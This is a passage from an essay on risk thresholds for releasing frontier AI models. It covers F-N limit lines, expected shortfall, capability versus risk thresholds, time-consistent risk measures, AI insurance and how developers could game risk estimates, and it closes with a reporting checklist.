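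Systems that meet the same line can also have very different expected harm. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, compares curves that just meet the line 0.01/n. If a system can have only one size of accident, its expected loss is 0.01 deaths a year, whatever that size is. If its curve follows the line at every death toll, its expected loss is 0.075 deaths a year, or 7.5 times as much. This ratio is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N, where N is the largest death toll on the graph. If the line extended to 8 billion deaths, the ratio would be about 23, and without a cap it would be infinite. A line with a slope of 1 and no cap therefore permits a power law with a tail index of 1, for which the mean and ES are infinite.

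Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, meaning the average harm, with extra weight on large accidents if society wants it. Averages add up exactly, so two systems that both pass or both fail their separate limits get the same result when they are combined and judged against the sum of those limits. ES guarantees this only for passing, which is the more important case. Two independent domains that each have an ES of 80 would both fail a limit of 75, but their combined ES is 100.6, so together they would pass a limit of 150.

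Another problem is that the weights in expected disutility can make losses implausibly large. Høj shows that a slope of 2 amounts to multiplying the value of each life by the number of deaths in the accident. If one life is worth 7 million Swiss francs, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs. With a slope of 3, it counts as 7,000 trillion, while the world produces less than 100 trillion a year. He recommends estimating the indirect effects of large accidents instead.

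A limit line is still a good way to display a release's risk, but a developer shouldn't use it as the only test.

### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds

Most AI companies' policies set capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, while a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm.

Supporters of risk thresholds can argue that these thresholds limit harm, which is what society cares about. A dangerous ability matters less if few attackers can get access to it, and more if a safeguard turns out to be weak. A limit measured in deaths also applies the same standard to biology and hacking, whereas two capability thresholds chosen separately might allow a hundred times more risk in one domain than in the other. A company that has fixed its limit in advance can't look at an estimate and then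 decide that this much risk is fine. Regulators also don't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date, since companies can look for the cheapest safeguards that meet the limit.

The argument for capability thresholds is that evaluators can measure a model's capabilities but cannot learn from testing it how many people would try to misuse it. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. Later attempts to estimate risk have strengthened this argument. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the highest estimate for novel weapons was 400 times the lowest. If the limit falls inside a range that wide, the company can put its estimate above or below the limit by choosing its assumptions.

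But capability thresholds have also become harder to apply since 2024. Some of the benchmarks are now too easy for the models, and Anthropic now declines to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Applying a capability threshold therefore requires judgement too.

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first set a risk threshold, then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would breach it, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. They argue that both kinds of threshold should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve.

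For example, suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an engineered pandemic. Ten groups try each year, and a group with a workable plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the remaining steps. The release reaches the limit when the model gives 1% of groups a workable plan, so that becomes the capability threshold. If the chance of completing the remaining steps is really 1 in 100, the threshold should be 0.1%.

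The error in the risk model carries over into the capability threshold, where it is harder to see. Combining the two thresholds still seems better than using either alone, because the company does the calculation before a particular launch depends on the answer, and critics can dispute the 1 in 1,000 figure directly.

### When today's review contradicts every later one

A developer reviews a model more than once, and new test results arrive between reviews. With ES, a release can fail today's review even though it is certain to pass the next one.

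Suppose the developer uses ES over the worst half of outcomes, with a limit of 9. A test next month will have one of two equally likely results. If the result is the first, the release has a 25% chance of causing a loss of 16 and a 75% chance of causing none. If it is the second, the release is certain to cause a loss of 8.

| | No loss | Loss of 8 | Loss of 16 | ES over the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
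| After the first result | 75% | 0 | 25% | 8 |
| After the second result | 0 | 100% | 0 | 8 |
| Today, before the test | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 10 |

After the first result, the worst half contains the 25% chance of losing 16 and another 25% with no loss, so the average loss is 8. Today, the worst half contains the 12.5% chance of losing 16 and 37.5% with a loss of 8, so the average loss is 10. The developer must refuse the release today, although it knows it will approve the release next month whatever the test shows.

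*Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2010) surveys conditions that rule out such conflicts. The strongest, usually called time consistency, requires that if one position is at least as risky as another after every possible result, it is also at least as risky today. The example violates even a much weaker condition, that a position acceptable in every scenario tomorrow should be acceptable today.

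With ES, a release can't pass today's review if it would fail every later one, so the opposite mistake can't happen. The worst halves after each possible result together make up half of today's outcomes, and their average loss is the average of the later ES values. Today's ES is the average loss over the worst half of all outcomes, so it is at least that high. If every later ES is over the limit, today's is too.

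ES can approve a release that has a good chance of failing a later review. Suppose a test next month will reveal, with equal probability, either a 50% chance of losing 16 or no danger. ES over the worst half of outcomes is 8 today, so the release passes, but a bad result would raise it to 16 and the release would fail. Acciaio and Penner describe a stricter property, called prudence, which they think suits regulators because it keeps them on the safe side as they update. Prudence requires today's risk figure to be at least the risk of next month's figure. Next month's ES is equally likely to be 16 or 0, so its own ES over the worst half is 16, and today's 8 is too low. This matters most for a developer about to publish a model's weights, because it can't withdraw them after a bad result.

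Few measures avoid these conflicts completely. Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved that the only time-consistent, law-invariant risk measures are the entropic measure, recalculated at each review from what is then known, and its limiting cases, the mean and the worst case. The theorem assumes that any loss with a positive probability has a positive risk, and that new information can arrive in each period. It allows negative values of θ, which favour gambling and make the measure non-convex. The original proof used infinitely many periods, but *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that two are enough.

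Roughly, a number that an analyst can calculate in stages must come from averaging some function of the loss and then applying the inverse function. Translation invariance leaves only exponential and linear functions. In the example, with θ = 0.05, the entropic risk is 5.3 given the first result and 8 given the second. Multiplying those two numbers by θ, averaging their exponentials and converting back gives 6.7 today, which matches a direct calculation from today's full distribution.

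Each measure the theorem allows has a drawback. The mean gives no extra weight to catastrophes, the worst case does not fall when they become rarer, and the other entropic measures are infinite for power laws. Beiglböck and colleagues allow more measures by weakening law invariance so that the number may also depend on when information arrives. A developer can then calculate ES after every possible test result and apply ES again to those values. In the table, both later values are 8, so this nested ES is also 8 and the release passes today.

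However, nested ES can be extremely cautious. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a test gives an alarming result, and the release then has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100. The overall chance of the loss is 0.01%, so ordinary ES at the 99% level is 1. Nested ES is 100, because ES is 100 after the alarming result and that result accounts for the worst 1% of test outcomes. Cancelling the test would reduce nested ES to 1, which gives the developer a dangerous incentive to learn less about the risk.

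Ordinary ES is probably the better choice for a developer with only a few reviews. Before refusing a release, the developer can calculate ES after each possible result of the next test. If the release would pass in every case, refusing it today would only delay it.

### Prices from insurers

An insurer could provide an outside estimate of the risk and would lose money if that estimate were too low. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm even though insured companies have less reason to be careful. Insurers can inspect their customers, demand safeguards and charge riskier ones more. Trout thinks this works best for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them. He recommends a narrow legal requirement that would lead the main developers to insure catastrophic risks through one specialised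 insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund this research.

Catastrophic misuse doesn't look like a normal insurable risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six classical criteria for insurability. Three of them are that insurers can assess the chance and size of a loss, that losses are independent, and that the maximum loss is bounded. Misuse fails the first, and it fails the second because of the shared causes described earlier. It fails the third in practice because the maximum loss is far more than any insurer can pay.

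Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that the risk from frontier AI agents is still largely unpriced and falls under insurance policies that don't mention AI. They suggest using evaluation scores to set premiums, because AI changes too fast for past claims to be a good guide. They think billions of dollars of coverage is achievable by 2030. They expect that covering biological weapons and other extreme risks will require a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds or government support.

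Even an accurate premium would understate society's risk, because the insurer's payout is capped. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. An insurer that pays at most $5 billion has an expected loss of $5 million a year, so a premium based on the insurer's loss would understate society's by a factor of 200.

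A developer could still infer a probability from the premium and compare it with its own estimate. Dividing $5 million by $5 billion gives back the 1 in 1,000. Real premiums also cover the insurer's costs and compensate it for bearing risk, so the result would usually be too high. Basel rules don't let banks use default probabilities inferred from market prices unless they correct for this kind of distortion.

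### How to game a number

Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and that uncertainty makes low estimates easy to produce. If a risk estimate is the product of eight factors and an analyst lowers each by 25%, the result falls by 90%. Each change could be well within the range experts consider plausible, so a reviewer who checked the factors one at a time might not object to any change.

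A company can also lower the number through choices that look technical. It can count losses over one year when an attacker would need several years to develop a weapon. It can compare its model with a competitor's instead of a world without AI, choose the ES level after seeing the results, or fit a tail distribution that caps losses at a low maximum. It can also split a release into several if every release faces the same limit. A product with an ES of 100 fails a limit of 25, but five products that each carry a fifth of the loss would pass separately with an ES of 20. Subadditivity ensures that the five ES values add up to at least the ES of the combined loss, so it prevents this only if someone adds them up and compares the sum with the limit.

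Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody can adjust the whole combined estimate. This makes manipulation harder, but it can also hide dependence between the steps, such as when a model helps with all of them at once, so someone still has to check the combined estimate. They also suggest using outside assessors, and note that regulators may have to produce their own estimates.

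The simplest protection against choosing rules to get a desired result is to fix the measure, level, period, baseline and limit before testing starts, and to publish any later change with the results under both the old and new rules. This also helps honest analysts, because it is hard to choose a tail assumption impartially when a launch depends on it.

### What to report

The checklist below uses the invented release from the discussion of heavy tails. That release has a 2% yearly chance of leading to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose the developer limits ES at the 99% level to 100,000 deaths.

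| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The measure, the unit, the period, whose loss it covers and the baseline | ES of deaths worldwide in one year, compared with a world without AI |
| Level | The level fixed in advance, with results at other levels and the mean | ES at 99%; the mean is 70 deaths with a tail index of 1.4 and 7,800 with an index of 0.7 |
| Tail assumption | The distribution, and at least one alternative | Pareto; ES is 5,700 with an index of 1.4 and 780,000 with an index of 0.7 |
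| Cap | The largest loss allowed, how the analyst treats losses above it, and the result with a lower cap | 8 billion deaths, with larger losses counted as 8 billion; with a cap of 80 million and an index of 0.7, ES is 190,000 |
| Dominant scenario | The events that contribute most to the number | With an index of 0.7, attacks deadlier than the Black Death account for about 80% of ES |
| Sensitivity | The assumptions that would change the decision | The release passes with an index of 1.4 and fails with an index of 0.7, under either cap |
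| Omissions | What the number leaves out | Unlisted routes, stolen weights, and attacks that combine this model with another company's |

The sensitivity row shows that ES can't settle this decision, because ES depends on a tail index that more tests of the model would not reveal. The developer can still reduce the chance of an attack. If better safeguards cut it from 2% to 0.25%, ES would be about 97,500 with an index of 0.7 and a cap of 8 billion, and under 1,000 with an index of 1.4. The release would meet the limit under both assumptions, although only narrowly under the first. The developer would need evidence that the safeguards prevent seven attacks in eight.
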